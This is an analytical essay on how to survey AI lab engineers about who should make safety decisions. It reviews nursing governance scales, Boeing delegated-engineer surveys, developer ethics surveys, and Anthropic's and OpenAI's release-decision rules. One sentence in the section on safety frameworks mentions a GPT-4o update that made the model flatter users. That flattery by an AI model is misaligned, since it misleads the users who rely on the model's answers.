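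In Villanova University's *Decisional Involvement Scale*, nurses rate a list of 21 decisions and activities twice, first by who has the main authority over each and then by who they would prefer to have it. A study of AI engineers would need the same comparison. The list covers areas such as staffing, recruitment and the quality of professional practice, and the ratings run from 1 (management only) through 3 (equally shared) to 5 (staff nurses only). The difference between the two scores is called "dissonance" and is the nearest precedent for a claim gap.

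Questionnaires about preferences are an imperfect match for this topic, because wanting to make a decision differs from claiming it as one's professional judgement. In an experiment that Tannenbaum describes, a company let about 200 clerks decide matters such as work assignments, holidays and overtime. Most welcomed the change, but a few preferred to follow directions. An engineer might likewise dread deciding whether safeguards are good enough, yet still think that engineers should decide. The survey should therefore ask who "should" decide, and refer to professional responsibility rather than personal wishes.

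The first half of the scale also records what nurses believe about who decides, and their managers may disagree. Villanova University lists a study in which staff nurses and nurse managers differed significantly over who was actually involved in decisions. If a lab's engineers and managers differed in the same way, part of the claim gap might come from engineers who didn't know what authority they had. A researcher could check this by comparing engineers' answers with the lab's written rules for each decision, as the Aston group might have done.

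The longest of these instruments is Robert Hess's *Index of Professional Nursing Governance*, which began with 88 items and later had 86. Respondents rate who controls each matter on a five-point scale from management only to staff only. The total score places a hospital in a range from traditional governance through shared governance to self-governance. In his validation study, Hess reports reliabilities of 0.87 to 0.91 for the six subscales and a test-retest figure of 0.77, which shows how closely people's scores match when they answer a second time. Scores also differed between hospitals that had adopted shared governance and those that had not. Researchers still use the index, most recently in *Using the Hess Index of Professional Nursing Governance to Explore Nurses' Perceptions* (2025).

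The table sorts the instruments by what they capture and by whether a lab could use them to learn who may stop a release.

| Instrument | What it captures | Could it show who may stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Hall's autonomy statements | General freedom at work | No |
| Breaugh's work autonomy scales | General freedom at work | No |
| Morgeson and Humphrey's autonomy items | General freedom at work | No |
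| Tannenbaum's control graph | Influence, or a claim to influence if the question contains "should" | Only who would sway the decision |
| Aston list of decisions | Formal authority | Yes, if stopping a release is on the list |
| Blegen's list of decisions | Something close to a claim | Only who should be able to |
| Decisional Involvement Scale | Perceived authority and preferred authority | Who seems able to, and who respondents wish could |
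| Hess's governance index | Perceived control | Only who seems able to |

The last three would need new items, since no hospital decides whether to release a model.

### A worked example

The table shows invented answers for five engineers at a lab. They say who should make two of the ten sample decisions, on a scale from 1 (management alone) to 5 (engineers alone). They also say who actually judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

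| Question | Ann | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should judge whether safeguards suffice? | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Who should choose the tests? | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Who does judge whether safeguards suffice? | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

On the averages alone, the engineers claim the first two decisions equally strongly. But they agree much less about the safeguards, and a simple formula measures by how much:

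agreement = 1 − (sample variance ÷ 2)

The sample variance measures how widely the answers spread around their mean. For the safeguards, the answers differ from the mean of 4 by 1, 1, 0, 0 and −2. Their squares add up to 6, and dividing that sum by 4 (one less than the number of engineers) gives a variance of 1.5. For the tests, the squares add up to 2, so the variance is 0.5.

The 2 in the formula is the variance of random answers when all five options are equally likely. Their mean is 3, and the squared distances from it are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2. Agreement is therefore 1 when everyone gives the same answer and about 0 when the answers are as scattered as random ones. It is 0.25 for the safeguards and 0.75 for the tests. Organisational psychologists call this measure *r*wg and usually trace it to a 1984 paper by James, Demaree and Wolf.

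The claim gap for the safeguards is 4 − 2 = 2, half the length of the scale, but it varies widely from person to person. Ann, Ben and Chloe each have a gap of 3, Dev has a gap of 1, and Eva has none, because she thinks management mostly decides and that it should. The five agree more about who decides (0.75) than about who should (0.25). A report that gave only the gap of 2 would wrongly suggest that Eva wants engineers to have more say.

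With five people, one answer can also change the result a lot. If Eva had answered 4 instead of 2, the mean would have risen only to 4.4, but agreement would have risen from 0.25 to 0.85. A researcher who surveys a small safety team should publish all the answers, as long as nobody could identify who gave them.

Agreement can be negative. If two engineers answered 1, one answered 3 and two answered 5, the variance would be 4 and the agreement −1. Researchers often report negative values as 0, but that would hide a team split into two camps.

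The comparison with random answers also makes agreement look higher than it is, since people who aren't thinking hard tend to choose the middle of a scale rather than every point equally. Suppose 40% of careless respondents would choose 3, 20% each would choose 2 and 4, and 10% each would choose 1 and 5. Their answers would have a variance of 1.2 instead of 2. Dividing the variance of the engineers' answers by 1.2 lowers agreement on the tests from 0.75 to 0.58, and on the safeguards from 0.25 to −0.25. The engineers still agree more about the tests, but it is hard to describe their view of the safeguards as shared.

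The level of agreement among respondents helps show whether a claim is professional or personal. A mean of 4 is some evidence of a common norm when agreement is high, but when agreement is low it may only show that some respondents feel strongly.

Interpreting the size of a gap also requires a comparison. Workers in nearly all the organisations Tannenbaum covered wanted more control than they had, so some gap is likely on almost any decision at almost any employer. A gap of 0.5 on all ten sample decisions would be unremarkable, but a gap of 2 for judging safeguards and 0.5 for everything else would probably reflect a specific view about who should judge safeguards. The gap's position on the scale also matters, because engineers who want to move from 1 to 3 want to share a decision that management now makes alone, while those who want to move from 3 to 5 want to take over a decision they already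 share.

### Vague questions

Two people asked "How much influence do you have over what goes on in your department?" can answer while thinking of entirely different things. In *Task-Relevant Control in Organizations*, Butterfield and Posner added questions about control over specific responsibilities to the usual general one. They surveyed 526 people at four levels in 20 regional offices of an insurance company. The results only partly supported the relationships they had predicted between control and the offices' effectiveness, but the specific questions do let a researcher know which decision the respondent had in mind.

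Another remedy is to ask for facts. Spector and Fox, in *Reducing Subjectivity in the Assessment of the Job Environment*, developed a ten-item scale. Seven items concern how often employees have to ask permission, for example to take a break or leave early, and three concern how often someone tells them what to do, when or how. According to the scoring guide, *Factual Autonomy Scale FAS*, reliabilities ranged from 0.81 to 0.87 across several samples.

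Spector and Fox compared the scale with the autonomy items of the Job Diagnostic Survey, an older and more general questionnaire. Employees' answers on the new scale agreed more closely with their supervisors' answers in one study and with their co-workers' answers in another. They also depended less on how satisfied employees were with their jobs. That would help at a frontier lab, where an engineer who is angry about one release might give low marks to everything.

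Questions about breaks would reveal little about safety, but the approach transfers easily:

- In the past six months, how often did you need a manager's permission to add a safety test to a release plan?
- How often did a manager shorten a test after it had started?
- How often did someone change the conclusion of a safety assessment you had written without your agreement?

Each question needs "this did not come up" as a possible answer. A lab makes only a few major releases a year, so an engineer who has never needed permission to delay one may never have tried to delay one.

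An engineer's claim to a decision is a view about who should make it, so facts about the engineer's job can't establish it. Questionnaires can measure such claims better by describing the decision precisely, for example as "whether to stop a single training run after an alert that nobody can explain".

### Totals that hide differences

Adding up the answers produces one number per lab but doesn't show which decisions engineers claim. On the ten sample decisions, the total would run from 10 to 50. An engineer who answered 3 to everything would score 30, and so would one who answered 5 to the first five decisions and 1 to the rest. The first engineer wants to share every decision, whereas the second wants engineers to control testing, safeguards and pauses, and management alone to decide on release, disclosure, customers and refusals.

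The same thing happens with real data. *Do All RN Types Have the Same Perceptions Regarding Professional Nursing Governance* reports the answers of 502 nurses at three hospitals on Hess's index. Their overall score indicated shared governance, as did four of the six subscales. But their score for control over personnel was "traditional", meaning that managers kept that control. At a lab, this score could matter more than the rest, since whoever controls hiring and firing also decides what happens to an engineer who refuses a task (decision 10).

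A score for a whole lab could also hide differences between projects. In *Managing Autonomy in Industrial Research and Development*, Gambardella, Khashabi and Panico (2020) studied how much freedom companies gave their researchers on each project. They found that researchers had more autonomy when the resources that made them more productive on a project were scarce or plentiful than when they were in between. An engineer who works on both a small experiment and a flagship model might truthfully give two different answers about who chooses the tests.

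The remedy is to report the mean, agreement and claim gap for each decision separately, and to name the project or type of model in the question. The ten rows of results fit on a page, though they are harder to put in a headline than one number.

### The easy middle answer

"Equally shared" is an easy answer to choose because it sounds reasonable, offends nobody and doesn't require the respondent to decide who would win an argument. It also means different things to different people. *The value of staff nurse involvement in decision making* describes focus groups with staff nurses and interviews with chief nursing officers from ten hospitals in Colorado. According to that study, nurses thought of involvement as a process among equals, while administrators thought of it as asking for input and then deciding. Both groups could have chosen "shared" on a questionnaire without realising that they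 disagreed.

Scoring can make this worse. On the 86-item version of Hess's index, a total between 173 and 344 counts as shared governance, which is an average answer from just over 2 to 4. An answer of 2 means that management decides with some input from staff, so a hospital whose nurses mostly answered 2 could count as having shared governance if a few answers were slightly higher.

A survey of engineers should replace the middle answer with something definite. For judging whether safeguards suffice, the five options could be:

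1. Management alone
2. Management, after hearing from engineers
3. Both, so the release waits unless both are satisfied
4. Engineers, after hearing from management
5. Engineers alone

The third option now gives each side a veto, which is much more power than engineers usually have when a decision is called "shared". The option is no longer clearly halfway between the ends of the scale, so researchers should report how many people chose each option as well as the mean.

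For decisions about stopping something, such as pausing a training run, the middle option should be "either, so the run stops if one side wants it to" instead of "both must agree". Requiring both sides to agree lets an engineer prevent a model's release, but it also lets a manager keep training going by saying nothing when an engineer wants a pause. An engineer who wants to be able to stop dangerous work would therefore choose "both must agree" for release and reject it for a pause, and she would look inconsistent if the questionnaire used the same wording for both.

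### Scales from other occupations

A scale that worked for nurses may fail for engineers, even with its wording adapted, because hospitals have a fairly clear line between staff nurses and management, while at a frontier lab one person can be on both sides of it. A lab survey should therefore name the roles it counts as management, and record whether the respondent supervises anyone or has a formal part in release decisions.

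The scale also omits other possible decision-makers. An AI agent may have chosen the tests, the board may have approved the release, or an outside evaluator may have judged the safeguards. An engineer who thinks a regulator should decide can't express that view with a number from 1 to 5, so the survey needs a "someone else" option and a follow-up question about who that is. Researchers should leave those answers out of the mean and report them separately.

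Hall's scale shows why a questionnaire's good record in one group isn't enough to rely on it in another. The engineers in Snizek's sample were aeronautical, nuclear and chemical engineers in the early 1970s, and the autonomy items later did badly among Wimmer's physicians. *Construct validity and internal consistency of Hall's Professionalism Scale* (2019) describes a more careful approach, in which researchers who could find no professionalism scale made for South African nurses tested whether Hall's worked for that group.

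A lab survey should start even earlier, with interviews in which a dozen engineers read each item aloud and explain what they think it means. If half think "choosing the tests" means deciding which dangers to look for and half think it means picking software, the researcher should split the item. A small group should then answer the corrected questionnaire twice, a few weeks apart. If their answers change a lot when nothing at the lab has changed, the questions aren't measuring a settled view.

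### Scenarios

Even a precise question leaves out the circumstances. An engineer might think that engineers should judge the safeguards when the danger is grave, or when the manager who disagrees has never tested a model, but not otherwise. Short scenarios can separate these reasons. Respondents read a description in which a few details vary, while the rest stays the same. In this one, the details in italics vary:

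> Your team has tested a filter meant to stop a new model from *helping someone make a biological weapon*. You think the filter is too weak. *The head of product, who has no technical background*, has read your report and thinks the filter is good enough. The company plans to release the model *tomorrow*. Who should decide whether the filter is good enough?

Respondents choose from the five definite options above, or "someone else". Each detail has one alternative:

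| What varies | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Helping someone make a biological weapon | Writing convincing scam emails |
| Who disagrees | The head of product, who has no technical background | A research manager who used to run these tests |
| Deadline | Tomorrow | In two months |

Three details with two versions each make eight scenarios. If 40 engineers each read four of them, chosen at random, the researcher gets 160 answers, or about 20 for each scenario. To find the effect of one detail, the researcher compares the average answers to its two versions, each based on about 80 answers. The analysis has to allow for each engineer giving four answers, since someone who favours engineers in one scenario will probably favour them in the next.

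If the average were 4.3 when the head of product disagreed and 3.1 when the former tester did (again, invented figures), the engineers would be claiming the decision mainly against people who lack expertise, and much less against management as such. Ontario's duty to object has a similar limit. A question about "management" in general would have mixed the two situations, and the result would have depended on which manager each engineer pictured.

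Varying the deadline tests whether engineers consider this a purely technical judgement. If they do, they should give the same answer in both versions. If they defer more when the release is tomorrow, they may be treating the judgement as partly a matter of scheduling, or they may just think it is too late to argue. A follow-up question about their reasons would help to tell these apart.

The effect of the stakes is harder to predict. Under the textbook's test, engineers might claim more when the danger is a biological weapon than when it is a scam email. They could also think that a possible catastrophe is too important for either engineers or managers to decide. Engineers who changed their minds for that reason would choose "someone else" and drop out of the average, so the means might barely move. The researcher would have to count those answers to detect the shift.

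## What engineers and AI developers have answered

Nobody appears to have put scenarios like these to the staff of a frontier lab. Researchers have asked engineers in older industries how they settle disagreements with managers, and have asked software and AI developers who is responsible when a product does harm. The earlier studies of research labs and factories suggest that engineers would claim the choice of technical methods, expect to share judgements about safety, and leave final responsibility to the people above them. Some of the engineers' and developers' answers fit that pattern, but others contradict it.

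### Engineers and managers at ten companies

Davis and his colleagues interviewed engineers and managers at ten firms in and around Chicago. The interviews covered ordinary technical decisions, so they mostly measured influence over those decisions.

Davis described two main kinds of firm. At "engineer-oriented" firms, quality came before everything except safety. Managers there rarely overruled engineers on an engineering question, though they might make the final decision when the issue was mainly cost or marketing. At "customer-oriented" firms, managers gave more weight to cost and timing, and expected engineers to argue for a point of view different from the managers' own. Engineers at these firms sometimes had to give up some quality, but not safety, to get a product out.

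By these accounts, engineers had more than a partial say in safety decisions, while managers decided cost and schedule. But engineers and managers usually tried to agree, so it is hard to tell who made the final decision.

The engineers stressed safety and quality but were not conscious of their profession's codes. Their standards must have come from somewhere else, such as their training or the firm's habits, so AI engineers could also share standards without a code. Engineers and managers generally communicated well, except about money, and an engineer who doesn't know what a delay would cost can't work out the cut-off for a release.

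Ten firms in one region are a small sample, and a firm with bitter disputes over safety might not have let researchers in to discuss them. The interviewees were also describing their own conduct, and few managers would tell a researcher that they traded safety for speed.

Davis reported that engineers and managers would compromise on quality but not on safety. *Ethical challenges in a technological environment* (1999), a published reply to Davis, makes the more basic objection that every company compromises on safety, in the sense of putting lives at some risk, and that the real discussion is about how to negotiate the risks. Davis also blamed the Challenger disaster on a breakdown in communication between engineers and managers. The reply uses a case study of a commercial airline to argue that trouble can equally come from an understanding that the two groups share.

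This resembles Vaughan's account of how NASA came to accept damaged O-rings. It also limits what any survey of claims can show. If a lab's engineers and managers both think two weeks of testing is enough, the engineers will report no interference and no claim gap, even if the testing misses a serious danger.

### Boeing engineers who act for the regulator

Unlike most AI engineers, some Boeing engineers have formal authority over safety decisions that comes from outside the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, authorises some Boeing employees to approve the company's work on the agency's behalf. They belong to a unit called an ODA, after the Organization Designation Authorization programme. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to judge a design as the FAA would. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* (2022)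 reports that manufacturers' ODA units routinely do more than 90% of the certification work on large aircraft.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. When the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated, a whistleblower gave it the results of a survey Boeing had conducted in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. More than 520 members of one Boeing unit took part, and 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of those, 80% had experienced it more than once. DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the committee and its aviation subcommittee, told colleagues that 29% were also concerned about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

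Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, emphasised at a hearing that 97% understood the process for reporting undue pressure. But engineers who understand the process may still expect to suffer for using it.

In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, schedules, and confusion over their dual role as FAA representatives and Boeing experts. These can put engineers under pressure even if no manager orders them to change a judgement. US law now covers part of this problem, since its definition of interference includes giving these engineers other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA.

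Boeing and the FAA have since repeated the exercise in different ways.

| Year | Who asked | Who answered | Reported pressure, interference or a lack of independence | Feared consequences or retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | More than 520 people | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | 60% of about 1,000 | 40% or 44% | 37% |
| 2021 | FAA | 32 people, from a unit of about 1,400 | 35% | Not reported |
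| 2022 | An outside firm hired by Boeing | 71% of about 1,000 | 14% | 24% |

Press reports differ on the 2019 survey. Aviation Week says 40.1% of respondents perceived interference, while Gates writes in *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary* that 44% reported undue pressure from management. The two figures may come from different questions.

The 2021 figure is much less precise than it looks because the sample was small. Levin, in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, reports that 35% of those surveyed raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. Aviación al Día's *FAA probing whether Boeing employees being pressured* (2021) gives the count as 11 of the 32 people interviewed. Even if the FAA had picked those 32 at random, the share in the whole unit could have been from about 20% to 50%.

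The fall to 14% in 2022 is encouraging, but some of it may come from changes in wording, because the outside firm had worked with the FAA on new questions. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who ran the survey, said that people who saw interference as a problem mostly cited examples from the past. About 49% of respondents thought interference was becoming less of a problem, 6% thought it was getting worse, and the rest saw no change.

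Fear of retaliation has fallen more slowly than interference and is now more common. At least one in ten respondents feared retaliation without having perceived any interference. Soltes told Gates that about 20% of employees report such a fear in similar surveys of large multinationals, which makes Boeing's 24% look fairly ordinary. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, called it "a terrible result". That level may well be too high for people whose job is to stop unsafe aircraft from flying.

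An expert panel set up by Congress looked for the causes. Its report, published in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Boeing had reorganised the unit to protect its members, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But the protection was incomplete:

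- Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors, whatever the new organisation chart showed.
- Company supervisors who controlled an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA.
- Some engineers who raised concerns about interference or retaliation found that their bosses treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not requested.
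- Managers could end up investigating safety reports from within their own reporting chain.

FAA staff also described cases in which FAA managers overruled both the unit's engineers and the FAA team overseeing them by making agreements with Boeing without consulting either group. The agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

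The MAX also shows how a business goal can settle a safety decision before any engineer has to approve it. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the older 737 to move to the MAX without expensive simulator training. The project's chief engineer told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that getting approval for this "was a design objective". In 2014, two years before the FAA ruled on training, a senior employee worried that adding cockpit alerts could threaten this objective.

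Davis would treat an order to keep a product under a certain weight as an ordinary technical problem, and a target for pilot training looks much the same. But Boeing's training target gave people a reason to leave out safety features. At an AI lab, a target for how rarely a model refuses requests could likewise give people a reason to weaken its safeguards.

Formal authority did not prevent the MAX's worst flaw either. Boeing employees signed off on the final design of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, after a redesign had made it considerably riskier. In June 2016, Boeing engineers had asked what would happen if a faulty sensor triggered the software, and whether pilots would struggle if it activated repeatedly. The committee found that their colleagues had largely dismissed these concerns or failed to address them adequately. A survey about pressure from managers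 might miss an engineer whose own peers had talked her out of a warning.

The Boeing surveys measured how much other people interfered with formal authority that engineers already had. They did not cover which decisions the engineers thought should be theirs, so they are better evidence of how others influence engineers' decisions than of which decisions engineers claim.

### Software and AI developers

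Software developers rarely have anything like the authority of Boeing's delegated engineers, and most researchers have asked them about responsibility rather than authority. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, included several ethics questions in its *Developer Survey* (2018). More than 100,000 people took the survey, though many skipped those questions. Of those who answered when asked who was ultimately most responsible for code that accomplishes something unethical, 57.5% chose upper management, 22.8% the person who had the idea, and 19.7% the developer who wrote it.

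That seems to strongly support the idea that developers hold management ultimately responsible for a wrong, but it doesn't show who they think has the right to decide. A developer can blame management for ordering the code and still think that whether to write it is up to her. In the same survey, about 80% thought they had an obligation to consider the ethical implications of their code, and 58.5% would refuse to write code for something they found extremely unethical. Another 37% said it would depend, and 5% would write it.

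The answers also changed when the question was about AI. Stack Overflow asked who was primarily responsible for considering the ramifications of increasingly advanced AI. About 28% of respondents chose a government or other regulator, 17% chose prominent industry leaders, and 48% chose "the developers or the people creating the AI". That last option could include a company's executives as well as its engineers, so the people who chose it were not clearly claiming the responsibility for developers. Still, the result counts against the view that developers simply leave such questions to their superiors.

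*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Most respondents wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority, and most thought machine learning institutions should review research for possible harms before publishing it. They trusted international and scientific organisations more than most technology companies to develop AI in the public interest.

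This is closest to a claim about decision 8, publishing a safety finding, but it is unclear who would be making the claim, because a review by an institution could mean a panel of fellow researchers or a company's lawyers. The survey also dates from 2019, when many of the respondents were academics and dangerous research results were mostly hypothetical.

Interviews give a better idea of how developers reason. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (2020), Will Orr and Jenny Davis interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia. The practitioners saw themselves as intermediaries between powerful organisations that set the terms of their work, users who decided what to do with the product, and AI systems that developed in ways nobody fully controlled. They accepted some responsibility themselves but attributed the rest to management, customers and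 even the software.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 people across five continents for *It's about power* (2023), which studied what happens when a developer objects. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry should exist, and included military work, surveillance and privacy. Many lacked the power to resolve these concerns, because they could not afford to lose their jobs or because their employers had reasons to carry on. These findings concern the engineers' influence and do not establish which decisions they claimed as their own.

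Griffin, Green and Welie interviewed 40 developers for *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023). The developers had some authority to intervene in their systems for ethical reasons, though how much varied widely, and they often failed to recognise how many ethical decisions they were already making. For example, an engineer who sets the pass mark for a safety test may see it as routine configuration, although it partly determines how dangerous a model can be before anyone raises an alarm. If a survey described that decision as "judging acceptable risk", she might say it belongs to management, even though she regularly makes it herself.

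All these studies predate the spread of AI agents that do much of a lab's technical work. An engineer whose agent wrote the code from a one-line instruction would now be puzzled by Stack Overflow's question about "the developer who wrote it". She might feel less responsible than a programmer did in 2018 because she wrote none of the code, or more responsible because nobody else was involved.

### Frontier lab staff

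Two surveys have targeted the staff of frontier labs. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, ran one between 26 April and 8 May 2023. It invited 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society, and 51 replied (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, *New Survey*, 2023). The respondents rated 50 statements about what labs should do, from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2).

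On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. Support reached 98% for assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities and having third parties audit models. The full paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), suggests that the abstract wording raised agreement. One statement, for example, was that labs should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". An engineer and a chief executive could both strongly agree with it while each expecting to decide what is sufficiently dangerous.

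None of the 50 statements gives a decision to engineers. A few do concern who should have authority, and they mostly point upwards:

| Statement | Who would gain authority | Rank out of 50 by average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| At least two people should make critical decisions in development and deployment | Not specified | 23 |
| A permanent committee of the board should oversee risk management | The board | 26 |
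| A senior executive should be responsible for risk management | Management | 27 |
| An audit team independent of senior management should report to the board | Internal auditors and the board | 36 |

The two-person rule comes closest to sharing decisions between engineers and managers, but two managers could satisfy it. Respondents also suggested 50 practices that were missing from the list, but the only two that more than one person named were an internal review board and a commitment to merge with or assist another lab.

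Lab staff were the most enthusiastic, with an average rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. The researchers reported these differences as statistically significant, but their test treated every rating as independent even though each person gave about 45. One person's general enthusiasm could therefore be counted about 45 times. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on any single statement.

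It is also unclear how many of the lab staff were engineers. Of the 33 respondents who let the researchers publish their names, eleven worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI. Some of them specialised in policy or ethics. The researchers chose people for their expertise in safety and governance, so the results do not represent lab employees in general. Much about the labs has also changed since 2023.

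The other survey is more recent and open to many more people. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, offers its 2026 survey to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The questions cover which concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns, and which channels they can use. Coventry University helped to develop the survey, and its ethics board approved it.

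The hardest problem in such a survey is confirming that anonymous respondents work at a lab. AIWI recruits people in ways meant to give some indication of where they work, and asks seemingly trivial questions that only an insider could answer. It also looks for contradictory answers and odd patterns in how people move through the survey. This is sensible, but it could put off the most cautious employees, who might notice that AIWI promises to collect no metadata yet also describes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey.

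People with a grievance are probably more likely to answer a survey by AIWI, a whistleblowing group, and every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works. The results may therefore overstate how common problems are but still describe them accurately. AIWI has said it will publish a report but does not appear to have done so yet.

Even a full set of results would mostly concern influence, because the questions, much like those in the Boeing surveys, cover whether people can raise a concern and what happens if they do. AIWI could have learned much more about which decisions people claim as their own by also asking, "When you last disagreed with a safety decision, who should have had the final say?"

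### Where the pattern fails

The evidence that engineers assign final responsibility upwards is stronger than the evidence that they claim methods as their own or share safety judgements, but it holds only for some questions. Stack Overflow's respondents blamed upper management for unethical code, and the experts in the 2023 survey supported giving boards and executives more responsibility for risk. But Stack Overflow's respondents most often held the creators of AI responsible for considering its consequences. The machine learning researchers looked to scientific and international organisations, and the Australian practitioners spread responsibility widely.

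There is little evidence on technical methods. At Davis's firms, managers rarely overruled engineers on engineering questions, which fits the pattern, but none of the larger surveys covered who should choose a method. Researchers may have thought the answer was obvious. It is less obvious for AI engineers, because choosing the tests (decision 1) is both a technical decision and a safety decision.

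The evidence on sharing safety judgements fits the pattern least well. Engineers at the firms Davis studied seem to have had more than a share in these judgements, and at Boeing some approvals could be given only by delegated engineers. Of those delegated engineers, 39% complained of *undue* pressure. The word implies that the pressure was improper, and so that the judgement belonged to them. This is probably the closest any of the large surveys comes to recording engineers claiming a decision as their own, although nobody designed the question to measure such claims.

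Boeing's engineers may have felt that way because the FAA had told them the judgement was theirs. If so, claims partly follow formal authority, and engineers at a lab that gave them the right to approve safety assessments might come to see approval as a professional duty, while those at a lab that asked only for their advice might be content to advise. If a survey found different claims at two labs, the difference could then reflect the labs' rules as much as the engineers' beliefs about their profession.

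## Who holds written authority over safety in frontier labs

Which safety decisions engineers claim as their own may depend partly on the rules they work under, so anyone comparing two labs needs to know each lab's rules first. The labs set out most of these rules in their safety frameworks.

Frontier labs' safety frameworks leave out many safety decisions because they cover only the worst dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users fell far below that threshold, so an engineer who wanted to stop it would have found nothing in the framework about who was entitled to decide.

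### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 8 July 2026, appears to be the current one. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its released models and of some models that only its staff use. The procedure has four steps:

1. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues comment on weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. The company usually asks outside experts for comments too.
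3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the draft and the comments and make the final determination.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

Besides covering technical questions, each report must explain whether the benefits of the models justify the risks. The staff experts draft this judgement, but the two executives can reject it.

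The second step has become looser. In version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic promised comments from "separate internal reviewers". In the July version, it promises only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", so the people commenting no longer have to be separate from the authors. Their comments still go to the board and the trust, even if the chief executive disagrees with them. A critical engineer therefore has some influence above the chief executive's level, but no authority.

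The board and the trust usually learn of a decision after the executives have made it. A Risk Report needs their approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. The policy doesn't name anyone to judge whether that argument played a major role. The judgement probably falls to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the two people whose power the rule limits. The policy also has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

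Most releases don't come with a Risk Report, but the Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve development and release decisions between reports. If a newly released model is significantly more capable than any Anthropic has analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis of it. In its next report, the company must also discuss whether its decisions to use powerful models internally still seem reasonable given what it has learned since. It might therefore reopen a question that an engineer argued and lost a few months earlier.

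Anthropic's board now has less say in choosing tests. When the company rewrote the policy in October 2024, it said its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The trust, however, has gained power. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't stop a release.

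Engineers also need information to challenge a decision. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. In the July version, it promises them to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted copy to other cleared staff. Anthropic says some facts are too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. The change may be sensible, but an engineer who receives the redacted copy can no longer be sure she has seen all the evidence behind a decision she disputes.

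### OpenAI

At OpenAI, the central body is the Safety Advisory Group, which the Preparedness Framework describes as a cross-functional group of company leaders. Before a release, the group receives a report on what the model can do. It can then decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for more evidence. If the model has crossed one, the group receives a second report on the safeguards and judges whether they are good enough. The framework doesn't identify who writes the reports, but the work is technical, so it presumably falls to engineers.

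The group then makes a recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or their designee. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept residual risk and whether to release. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

The advisory group has some authority of its own. It approves the threat models, the company's accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm, and decides doubtful cases about which models the framework covers. But leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes final decisions for the group when needed. If a member repeatedly opposed releases, leadership could let their term expire within a year instead of dismissing them.

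Leadership can also act without the group. In the framework's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it can't block a release by delaying its review. The same clause lets leadership stop a dangerous model without waiting for the group, but it also means a release could go ahead before the group has considered an engineer's evidence.

OpenAI's board can reverse any decision under the framework, but a release goes ahead unless the board acts. Anthropic's policy doesn't give its board the power to reverse ordinary decisions, but in marginal-risk cases nothing goes ahead until the board and the trust agree. Anthropic's rule is the better safeguard when a board is busy or poorly informed, because the board's inaction delays the release. OpenAI has its own version of the marginal-risk argument, under which it can relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably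 dangerous model without similar ones. It has to acknowledge this publicly and stay more protective than the other developer, but it doesn't need the board's approval.

The events around Astra show how much discretion the written rules leave. The framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened its security requirements and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, which is narrower than stopping all development. The announcement attributes the decision to test results and "expert assessments" but doesn't name the person who made it.

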